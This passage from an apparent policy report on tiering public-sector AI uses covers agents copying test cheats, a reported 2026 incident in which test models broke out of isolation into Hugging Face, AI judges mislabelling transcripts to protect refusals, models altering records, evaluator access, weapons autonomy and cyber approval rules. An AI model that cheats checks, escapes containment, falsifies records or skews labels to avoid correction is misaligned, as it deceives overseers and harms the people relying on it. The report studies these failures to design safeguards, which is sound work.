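Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On the first problem, 30% of all agents cheated, or 12% when agents that followed the rules posted warnings. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, so the cheating didn't always last.

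Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted.

A benefits office could create the same problem with a form that requires a tax number, which some claimants don't have. An agent can complete the case by inventing a number, and other agents may do the same if they can see finished cases. The office should therefore test agents in the groups they will work in and give them a way to report that they can't complete a task.

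### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be working in isolation broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Agents that should have worked separately found ways to communicate, and some adopted goals from others. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any of the company's models.

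Critics blame the people who ran the tests. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the operators had not reliably enforced any limits. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools calls switching off safeguards a human decision. Lawfare objects that OpenAI's account also advertises how capable its models are.

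OpenAI's findings partly support the critics. The company had not applied the safeguards its customers get, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. In later tests, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

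But the models' behaviour evidently mattered as well as the poor containment. OpenAI quotes agents that wrote in their reasoning that the target was probably out of bounds but continued anyway, while others refused to take part. Written reasoning is, however, an imperfect guide to why a model acts. An agency can't retrain a commercial model, so it has more to gain from improving containment.

### Permissions count as well as purpose

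A tool that drafts letters would normally get a low tier because of its purpose. But if it can also send the letters and change claim records, a misaligned model could do much more damage.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools can turn a wrong answer into an action that is hard to reverse. It proposes four tiers, from low (output that people can easily verify) to critical (irreversible harm), and warns against using low-tier safeguards in higher tiers. But its examples are mostly sectors and tasks, and it puts scheduling in the second-lowest tier, even though a scheduling assistant that can read every minister's email belongs higher.

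For the letter-drafting tool, each extra permission adds a different danger:

| Permission | What could go wrong | A suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft from text that staff paste in | A caseworker signs a misleading letter | The caseworker compares the letter with the decision |
| Search claimants' files | The tool reveals someone's medical details | Access only to the open case, with a record of each search |
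| Send letters | Thousands of people get a wrong notice within an hour | A cap on letters per hour and a delay before sending |
| Change records or payments | The tool alters evidence or stops a payment | Separate approval, and a log that the tool can't edit |

The tier should reflect the worst thing the system could plausibly do with its permissions, even if nobody intends it. This would move many ordinary AI office assistants into higher tiers. In most cases the agency should remove a permission instead of adding reviewers. For example, an office loses very little if its AI tool saves letters in a folder for a caseworker to send, instead of sending them itself.

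Limits on permissions also help when an agent misbehaves for reasons other than misalignment, such as an attacker's instructions. Syed and colleagues cite tests in which instructions hidden in a document or web page misled an agent based on GPT-4, an older model, about a quarter of the time. An agent that can't send email can't leak a file by email, whether or not an attacker misled it.

In the laboratory simulation, the agent could change the experiment and also wrote the report on it. Gemini disclosed what it had done only when the project lead asked specific questions. An agency shouldn't rely on an agent's account of its own work, so another system should record the agent's actions.

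### Forty small uses of one model

Suppose forty offices use the same model to check whether applications are complete, and each office handles 300 applications a day. The use is in a low tier at every office, because a missing document usually causes only a delay. But the model has a defect that makes it mark attachments as checked when it can't open them. This happens in 2% of applications.

Each office gets six faulty cases a day, and its staff recheck 50 applications a week. They find one faulty case a week on average and may well mistake it for a clerical error. Across all forty offices, the defect affects 240 applications a day, or 14,400 in 60 working days. If the offices pooled their checks, they would find about 40 faulty cases a week and could probably see the pattern. Sharing a model therefore also has an advantage, because an office that finds a defect can warn the other 39.

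The risk of an outage changes in a similar way. Suppose each model has a 1% chance each year of a defect so serious that the government must switch the model off. If the forty offices used forty unrelated models, they would lose 0.4 models a year on average, and the chance of losing ten or more in one year would be less than one in 100 billion. If they all use one model, the average number of offices affected is the same, but there is a 1% chance each year that all forty lose it together, which is called a common-cause failure. If each office needed 15 extra staff to do the work by hand, the government would have to find 600 people at once.

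None of the forty deployments is critical alone, but the government's combined dependence on the model belongs in a high tier. The government needs a list of everything that uses the model, shared defect reports, and a fallback that can serve all forty offices, rather than more reviewers in each one. It should also try each new version in a few offices before the rest adopt it.

Splitting the offices between two unrelated models would reduce the chance of losing all forty in the same year to 0.01%. The chance of losing twenty would rise to about 2%, and the government would have to test two models. The split is probably worthwhile if the government can cope with losing twenty offices but not forty.

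Xavier lists "cumulative institutional dependence" among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI and suggests regular reviews, such as every quarter or six months, covering model updates and dependence on suppliers. He also proposes controls that apply automatically after certain incidents. For example, if one office finds that the model fakes its checks, the rules could require every office to suspend that function until someone has tested it.

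### A second model as a check

An agency may have one model check another because people review slowly and miss many errors. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same things. The share of decisions that stay wrong after the check is

e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

where e is the first model's error rate, s is the share of its errors that the checker can't see because it has the same weakness, and m is the share of the other errors that the checker misses. Suppose the first model gets 2% of 100,000 decisions wrong and the checker misses 10% of the errors it is able to see. With no shared weakness, 200 wrong decisions remain. If the models share half their weaknesses, 1,100 remain.

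An experiment by Lynch and colleagues suggests that models from the same family can share such a weakness. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and asked them to label whether the model had complied. The correct label was always "no", but the prompt said the developer would use transcripts with that label to discourage such refusals in future models. Five Claude models gave the wrong label 62% to 86% of the time, compared with 1% to 14% for models from four other developers.

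The stated consequence clearly mattered, because Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74% to 3% when the prompt instead said that the developer would discourage compliance. But the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so judges from other developers might fail just as badly on other subjects.

A check by the same model can also work well. In Vaid's experiment, a reviewer using the same model as the agents it checked rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rule was clear and the violation was visible in the code. A checker from the same model family is much less reassuring when the task requires a judgement about what is right.

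Using a different developer's model doesn't guarantee independence either. In the simulation of the dishonest founder, models from DeepSeek, xAI, OpenAI and Moonshot all altered records in at least 17 of 20 runs. An agency should therefore plant known errors and count how many both models miss. Where possible, it should also use ordinary software for simple checks, such as whether anyone opened an attachment.

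The wording of the checker's instructions also affects its accuracy. A stricter definition reduced the Claude judges' wrong labels to between 7% and 23%, but several of them then often refused to give a label. The checker needs a clear way to decline a case and pass it to a person. The agency also shouldn't tell the checker more than necessary about what will happen after it answers.

### A model on the government's own computers

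Running a model on government computers gives the government more control over it but doesn't change what the model tends to do. DeepSeek V4 altered records in 20 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 17 of 20, and both are open-weight models that a ministry could run itself.

The ministry might even lose some protection. A commercial service can include instructions, filters and monitoring that a downloaded model lacks. OpenAI achieved its hundredfold reduction through additions like these, without changing the model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns that its newer Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks.

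A government that runs its own model must therefore do much of the testing itself. It has to test the model with the permissions it will have when deployed, monitor it in use, and repeat the tests after each update. A small agency can't do all this well, so a central team should test the model and share the results. Each agency would then test only its own instructions, data and permissions.

Control does make some tests easier. The government can keep one version indefinitely and run thousands of trials without the developer's consent. With an open-weight model, it can also examine the internal calculations. Vaid did this with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that showing the model an accepted cheat moved its internal activity partway towards the pattern produced by telling it that cheating was allowed. Such evidence is still hard to interpret, but an agency that rents a closed model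 usually can't collect it.

### What outside evaluators can establish

Most agencies can't inspect how a company trains and monitors its models, so they depend on outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed the misalignment risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

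Testing only the finished model leaves large gaps. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its models, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused access to a new model after limited internal use revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed.

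Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators more access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. These steps are useful, but the pledge doesn't settle what an auditor may see or publish.

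OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert their own controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

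Evaluators are also limited in what they can publish. METR's first report under the new access to Anthropic examined how far AI speeds up the company's research. According to that report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Officials can't check a conclusion without the evidence, but these disclosures help them see how much of it they must take on trust.

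Evaluators can't prove that a model never fails in a particular way, only that it can. If a model behaves well in 20 out of 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be about 14%. In general, n clean runs allow 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n, so showing a rate under one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. The result applies only to situations like the ones in the test, and only if the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test.

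Results may also not carry over to a government's own version of a tool. Kutasov and colleagues found that in one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when it was given a name other than Claude. A ministry that gives its assistant a new name and new instructions can't assume the published results still apply.

A tier for critical deployments should require both an outside evaluation of the provider and a local test of the deployment. Good results can help an agency choose a model, but they shouldn't move a deployment to a lower tier, because a failure would still do just as much harm.

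### Do ordinary reliability and institutions matter more?

Sceptics can fairly point out that the blackmail and sabotage happened in simulations and the Hugging Face incident during a test, whereas ordinary errors harm people every day. Xavier argues that results in the public sector depend more on routines, organisation and accountability than on the quality of the model. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly treat much of the near-term cyber risk as a problem of deployment and containment, which any organisation can work on without owning an advanced model.

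A rough calculation suggests that ordinary error does more harm than misalignment in a benefits office. A model that decides a million claims a year and gets 2% wrong makes 20,000 wrong decisions. Suppose misalignment also has a 1% chance each year of causing 100,000 wrong decisions, or 1,000 a year on average. Ordinary error then does 20 times as much harm, and the chance of misalignment would have to reach 20% a year for the two to be equal. Nobody knows the real chance, but an office with slow appeals and overworked reviewers should probably fix those problems before addressing misalignment.

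The average is a poor guide where one event could be disastrous. A grid operator can tolerate many small forecasting errors but not an agent that disables the safety equipment to meet a target. Even if the sceptics are right, forty offices that depend on one model are still at risk, because an ordinary defect could stop them all as easily as misalignment could.

The two views mostly lead to the same safeguards. Narrow permissions, separate logs and a tested fallback protect against bad data, attackers and careless staff as well as misaligned models, so an agency can justify them without settling how likely misalignment is. A checker from a second developer or a trial with hundreds of agents is harder to justify by those other risks alone. An agency could reasonably reserve these for deployments that can do serious harm before anyone has time to step in.

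## How should defence and cyber uses be tiered?

The civilian schemes exclude the uses of AI most likely to kill someone. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though it does cover a tool that an army shares with the police. M-25-21, the US memorandum on civilian uses, excludes AI in national security systems. US law counts a system as one of these if it involves intelligence work or the command of forces or weapons, or if a military mission directly depends on it. Systems for routine administration, such as payroll, don't count. The memorandum therefore covers a Pentagon tool that ranks job applicants but not one that ranks targets.

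There are decent reasons for separate defence and cyber rules. Some civilian safeguards make little sense in war, since an army can't let its targets appeal its decisions, and publishing a list of AI uses could help an enemy. But defence and cyber uses still need their own tiers. Until June 2026, two documents provided most of these tiers in the United States.

### The 2024 framework and its repeal

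The White House issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* in October 2024. It banned some uses and classed others as high-impact, with the same "principal basis" test that M-25-21 now applies to civilian uses. These were the main entries:

| Subject | Prohibited | Presumed high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | Estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people in charge | Identifying or tracking someone in real time by biometrics alone, for military or police action |
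| Nuclear weapons | Removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end their use | Designing or managing sensitive nuclear materials |
| Intelligence | Issuing a report based only on AI without warning the reader | Using AI as the sole means of producing finished analysis |
| Individuals | Tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights | Labelling someone a suspected terrorist, if this could affect their safety, liberty or job |
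| Immigration | Making the final decision on someone's status | Significantly influencing that decision |
| Cyber | No specific entry | Malicious software that rewrites its own code or spreads without human oversight |

High-impact uses needed a risk assessment, realistic tests, training against automation bias and, where practicable, an independent review. Agencies also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, a useful requirement that civilian rules seldom include. Waivers could last up to a year at a time. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an archived copy of the framework, departments had to publish the number of waivers every year, so the rules required more openness about waivers for secret uses than for civilian ones.

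The framework almost certainly no longer applies. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". The framework carried out one section of NSM-25. Its repeal doesn't make everything on the banned list legal, because several of the acts it covered were already unlawful. But the conditions on casualty estimates, for example, were set out in the framework and almost certainly lapsed with it.

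NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September. The policy should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, the civilian memorandum, "to the extent appropriate". M-25-21 could be a poor model for the hardest cases, since it was never meant to deal with casualty estimates or nuclear weapons. A separate annex is classified, so outsiders may not learn all the rules.

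Commentators disagree about whether NSPM-11 makes AI governance more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as putting fast adoption ahead of cautious governance. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little guidance on protecting rights, whereas the old framework set out concrete steps. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious, custodial attitude in the memorandum and in an executive order on AI security from the same week.

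NSPM-11 says little about who checks an AI system's output, beyond holding commanders accountable and requiring tests. It is much firmer on independent control. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also buy from several suppliers and, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Exceptions can last a year at most. The civilian memorandum has the opposite emphasis, with seven practices for high-impact uses and only general advice about lock-in.

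The control rule is sensible, but NSPM-11 lets agencies meet it "through contractual clauses or other means". If a supplier switches off a model during an operation, a clause gives the government grounds to sue, but a lawsuit won't restore the model in time. For a critical deployment, the agency needs a copy of the model that the supplier can't access.

### What the Pentagon requires of weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is still in force. It requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

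Under the directive, a person can exercise "appropriate" judgement without approving each shot. Suppose a commander checks that no civilians are nearby, then sends a drone to destroy any radar of one type within a ten-kilometre square over the next half hour. The commander's judgement about the place, time and kind of target could be enough. The directive requires such weapons to finish within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask for new instructions. It doesn't define "appropriate", so the standard depends heavily on who applies it.

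The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A category such as "any tank of this model" is too general to count as a specific group, so the radar-hunting drone is autonomous.

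Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, limits the risk to people and things that aren't targets, and has passed or will get realistic tests and a legal review. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs approval again. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

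Many systems don't need these reviews at all:

| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks radars by itself | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles fired at a crewed ship | Autonomous, but exempt as defence against sudden attacks | No |
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
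| Software that proposes targets to an officer | Semi-autonomous if it is part of a weapon system; otherwise not covered | No |
| Agent that disconnects computers or attacks a network | Not covered, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities | No |

The exemption for missile defence is reasonable, since the weapon may fire only at objects, an operator must be able to stop it, and the alternative may be losing the ship. But the military service that wants a weapon normally argues that it qualifies for an exemption, so the service has the same conflict of interest as a civilian agency that classifies its own tools. Outsiders can't check the result. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to give any information about specific weapons and the review process.

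NSPM-11 also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by 3 September 2026, with annual reviews afterwards. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version in August. No new version appears to have come out by early December.

The reviews also rely on work that the Pentagon hasn't finished. Reviewers must verify that any AI in a weapon follows the department's strategy for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the 64 efforts in that strategy were incomplete in April 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of the strategy had filled three of its ten posts and that its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

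The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had found risks in operational use, four said the project's requirements did not match the department's principles, and three said they didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so officials may honestly not know yet, but they should know by the review before fielding.

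### Software that only proposes targets

The main gap in a rule about weapons is software that proposes targets but doesn't fire at them, such as Maven, the Pentagon system that suggested hundreds of targets in the Iran war. Directive 3000.09 applies to such software only if it is part of a weapon system. Even then, the directive treats suggesting and prioritising targets as semi-autonomous functions, provided that an operator keeps control over the selection. Either way, the software doesn't need the senior reviews. Yet it can influence who dies more than a homing missile does, because it helps choose where the missile goes.

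The best-known evidence on how people review such proposals comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source said officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Sources also said a sample check had found the system wrong about 10% of the time.

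The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The sources were anonymous, so the figures are uncertain. But if the account is right, even a careful officer could hardly have made the check work, because confirming that someone is a man can reveal that the wrong person is carrying a phone, but not that the system has mistaken a civil defence worker for a fighter.

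There seems to be no public figure for how long US officers spend reviewing each of Maven's proposals, but the arithmetic is much the same in any army. Suppose a system proposes 300 targets a day, and properly checking the original images and reports takes half an hour per target. The reviews would take 150 hours, which requires 19 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could finish in 100 minutes. A commander who wants more targets will feel pressure to switch from half-hour reviews to 20-second ones, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't prevent this.

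*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions instead, and notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition.

A broader definition could cover weather forecasts, maps and translation, which all influence strikes, and three very senior officials can't review every program that an intelligence officer opens. A workable line would be to include only software that identifies a particular person, vehicle or building as a target. That software should get the same tests and senior approval as an autonomous weapon. The approval should set a maximum number of proposed targets per reviewer, and the system should record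 which evidence each reviewer opened.

The military should also measure how often reviewers catch wrong proposals. Planting false cases among real ones is too dangerous here, because a false target that reviewers miss could get someone killed. Testing reviewers in exercises with recorded data is safer, though they may be more careful when they know it is an exercise.

### Allied rules and the United Nations

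Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the US standard, it permits defences against very fast missiles to fire before anyone could react. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added a binding directive, JSP 936, which covers AI across defence instead of only weapons and requires more senior approval for riskier projects. A British system that proposes targets therefore can't avoid assessment just because it doesn't fire. This scope is a better starting point than the American definition, although "context-appropriate" is as vague as "appropriate".

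Allies who fight together may have to apply several standards to one strike. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes three policy formulations among Australia's partners and a case in which authorisation has to happen within seconds. It offers draft procedures for units because there are none yet in formal doctrine. Officers in a joint headquarters should probably agree beforehand whose rule applies, and the strictest rule is the simplest choice.

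International law won't settle this question soon. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations, but the talks under the convention work by consensus, so a few military powers can block a result. The convention's expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The existing law of war applies to all weapons, but no binding treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and international forums have no agreed definition of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

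The US Congress may act sooner. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and from planning attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement. The rule on planning could cover software that proposes targets. However, the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would involve, so it could protect people no better than the phrase it copies.

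### Which cyber actions should wait for approval?

Neither US document now says much about defensive cyber agents. Directive 3000.09 excludes them, and the 2024 framework's entry on self-spreading software has gone. A tier for "cyber defence" as a whole would be too broad anyway, because one agent can take actions that differ enormously in speed and reversibility. It makes more sense to set a rule for each action:

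| Action | Time available | Can staff undo it? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Seconds | There is little to undo, though false alarms use up attention | The agent |
| Isolate one computer | Seconds to minutes | Usually within minutes | The agent, except for listed machines such as an emergency dispatcher's |
| Disconnect a hospital network | Minutes to hours | The connection, within hours or days; harm to patients, perhaps never | A named person who knows what the hospital needs to keep running |
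| Act on someone else's system | Usually hours or days | Often not | A senior official with legal authority, for each operation |

Prior approval can cost more than it protects. Let F be the harm from a wrong disconnection, and D the extra harm from waiting when the attack is real. If p is the share of alarms that are real and c is the share of false alarms that an analyst catches, asking first is worthwhile only if

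D / F < c(1 − p) / p

This slightly favours approval, because it assumes that the analyst never rejects a real alarm. Suppose 20% of alarms are real and the analyst catches 80% of the false ones. The right-hand side is then 3.2, so asking first is better only if waiting does less than 3.2 times as much harm as a wrong disconnection.

Wrongly isolating a clerk's laptop loses half an hour of work. Waiting 15 minutes during a real attack might let the intruder reach a hundred other machines, so the harm from delay (D) is perhaps 100 times the harm from a false alarm (F), and the agent should act at once. Wrongly disconnecting the hospital network could delay surgery and hide test results. If waiting would do a fifth as much harm as that, the agent should ask first.

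If the detector were more accurate, so that 90% of its alarms were real, the threshold would fall to about 0.09, and under the formula the agent would disconnect the hospital without asking. That would be a mistake, because a detector's accuracy in ordinary months is a poor guide to its accuracy against an attacker who wants the hospital offline. Such an attacker could imitate a worse attack and let the agent do the damage. An agency should keep human approval for actions that an enemy would like to provoke, however accurate the detector seems.

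The approver may be asleep or in a meeting, so the rule also has to cover what the agent does when nobody answers. After five minutes without a reply, for instance, the agent could block traffic from outside the hospital but leave the wards connected to the laboratory.

Speed matters less in some cyberattacks than sellers of automation suggest. In May 2021 criminals encrypted computers across Ireland's public health service, which shut down all its IT systems to contain the damage and took months to recover. An independent review found that the attackers had got in eight weeks earlier and that the service had missed several chances to respond to warnings. Investigating those warnings could have prevented the shutdown, and a ten-minute wait for human approval at any point in those eight weeks would have made little difference.

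Acting on someone else's system is different in kind from defending one's own, because the server directing an attack may be one that the attackers hijacked from a clinic, perhaps in a friendly country. Deleting files there could hurt patients or start a diplomatic dispute. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that written instructions are not enough to keep an agent out of other people's computers. A defending agent should therefore have no credentials or network route that would let it try to get in.

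### British and American tests of cyber ability

The time defenders have depends partly on how well AI can attack. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise two government evaluations from 2026 that give some idea of this.

In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on AI models' attempts at a simulated attack on a realistic company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none finished it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. The models did badly at reverse engineering and at managing several processes at once, and their attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect.

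In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, against leading closed models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code they chose, through 41 recent flaws in a browser component | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
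| Attempts that completed the whole network attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of success can keep trying. If each attempt cost about £65, as in the British test, a success would cost £650 on average.

The simulated network was weakly defended. The evaluators had also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. Nobody can rely on safeguards to limit Kimi K3 in the same way, because its own are weak and anyone can download the model. Stronger models have come out since July, so these figures probably understate what attackers can now do.

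### Depending on a foreign model

The skills that help an attacker break in also help a defender find the weakness first. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. A British or French agency that wants this ability has to get it from an American company, because no domestic model is nearly as capable. The June 2026 withdrawal showed that the US government can cut off access within hours.

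The open-weight alternative is weaker and mostly Chinese. The gap of 0 to 20 on the browser test measures the ability to exploit a flaw fully. A defender only has to find and fix the flaw, so the gap in defensive work may be smaller. Woodward and Rogoyski call the danger prospective rather than immediate, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. They suggest the more urgent problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

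The dependence matters more for some cyber uses than for others. An agent that isolates infected computers has to work during the attack, possibly without an internet connection, so it should run on machines the agency controls. Isolating computers doesn't require the best available model. A model that searches software for flaws can be much harder to replace, but it keeps most of its value through a short interruption because the repairs staff have already made remain in place.

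Searching for flaws in the software that runs a government's own secret network belongs with the uses that need a model on computers the government controls. The findings amount to a list of ways to break in, and if the model is rented from a foreign provider, the provider's home state might obtain them. Renting a foreign model to search public software reveals little.

Even the US government rents most of its leading models rather than building them. One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* wants the government to use its buying power to avoid capture by a few firms. Smaller countries have less to bargain with and might do better to negotiate access together.

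### Does speed justify more machine autonomy?

In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He complained that staffing and committee cycles take months or years. NSPM-11 adds that rivals already use autonomous military technology with little regard for human oversight. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. It should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

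Part of this argument is hard to dispute. Nobody can approve each shot when dozens of drones attack a ship at once, and a country that required approval would lose the ship. Isolating a compromised laptop from a network can't wait for approval either.

But Hegseth's complaint is about how fast the Pentagon adopts a system, whereas the ship needs a system that acts fast once it is in service. If anything, the need for fast action makes testing beforehand more important, because nobody will be able to correct the weapon while it fires. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, whom Oliverio quotes, argues that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, since testing shows operators what a system can and can't do. Delay also does harm, because a defensive drone that spends two years in review protects nobody during that time.

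Human approval may be a weak safeguard when it is rushed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. British investigators found that the soldiers had about one minute to decide, and that the criteria for recognising that type of missile were far too broad, given what Iraq had. Someone could have narrowed those criteria weeks before the battery was in danger, when there was time to think.

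An enemy who learns the limits set beforehand can exploit them. If a cyber agent may isolate only 20 computers an hour, for example, an attacker will try to infect 200. Reaching a limit should therefore trigger a call to a person instead of simply stopping the defence. The agency should also keep the exact number secret and test it against people trying to beat it.

Both sides can accept a weapon or agent that acts without approval against incoming missiles or infected laptops. They disagree about attacks on people, where a mistake is irreversible and the commander often has more than a minute to decide. The argument from speed is weakest in these cases, and a military that wants to remove the human decision should have to show, for that use, that waiting for one would cause more deaths than it prevents.

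## How should benefits and court uses be tiered?

Benefits offices and courts seldom have to act within seconds, so the argument for letting a ship's guns or a cyber agent act without approval hardly applies to them. Their main problem is scale, because one fault in a benefits system can harm tens or hundreds of thousands of people before anyone fixes it.

### Three benefits programmes that went wrong

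Australia used its Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the software took someone's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings the person had reported. Anyone with a discrepancy had to explain it. If they didn't provide enough information, the government declared a debt, which it could take from their benefits, tax refund or bank account.

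Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and truthfully reports no earnings for the next 13 fortnights. Averaging the A$13,000 over the whole year gives A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights without work and wrongly charges the student A$2,600.

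The government had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone. It claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the number of people at 526,000 and says the scheme raised about 20,000 debts a week, as many as human decision-makers had raised in a year. The scheme continued even though tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging and the government had legal advice against it. A royal commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

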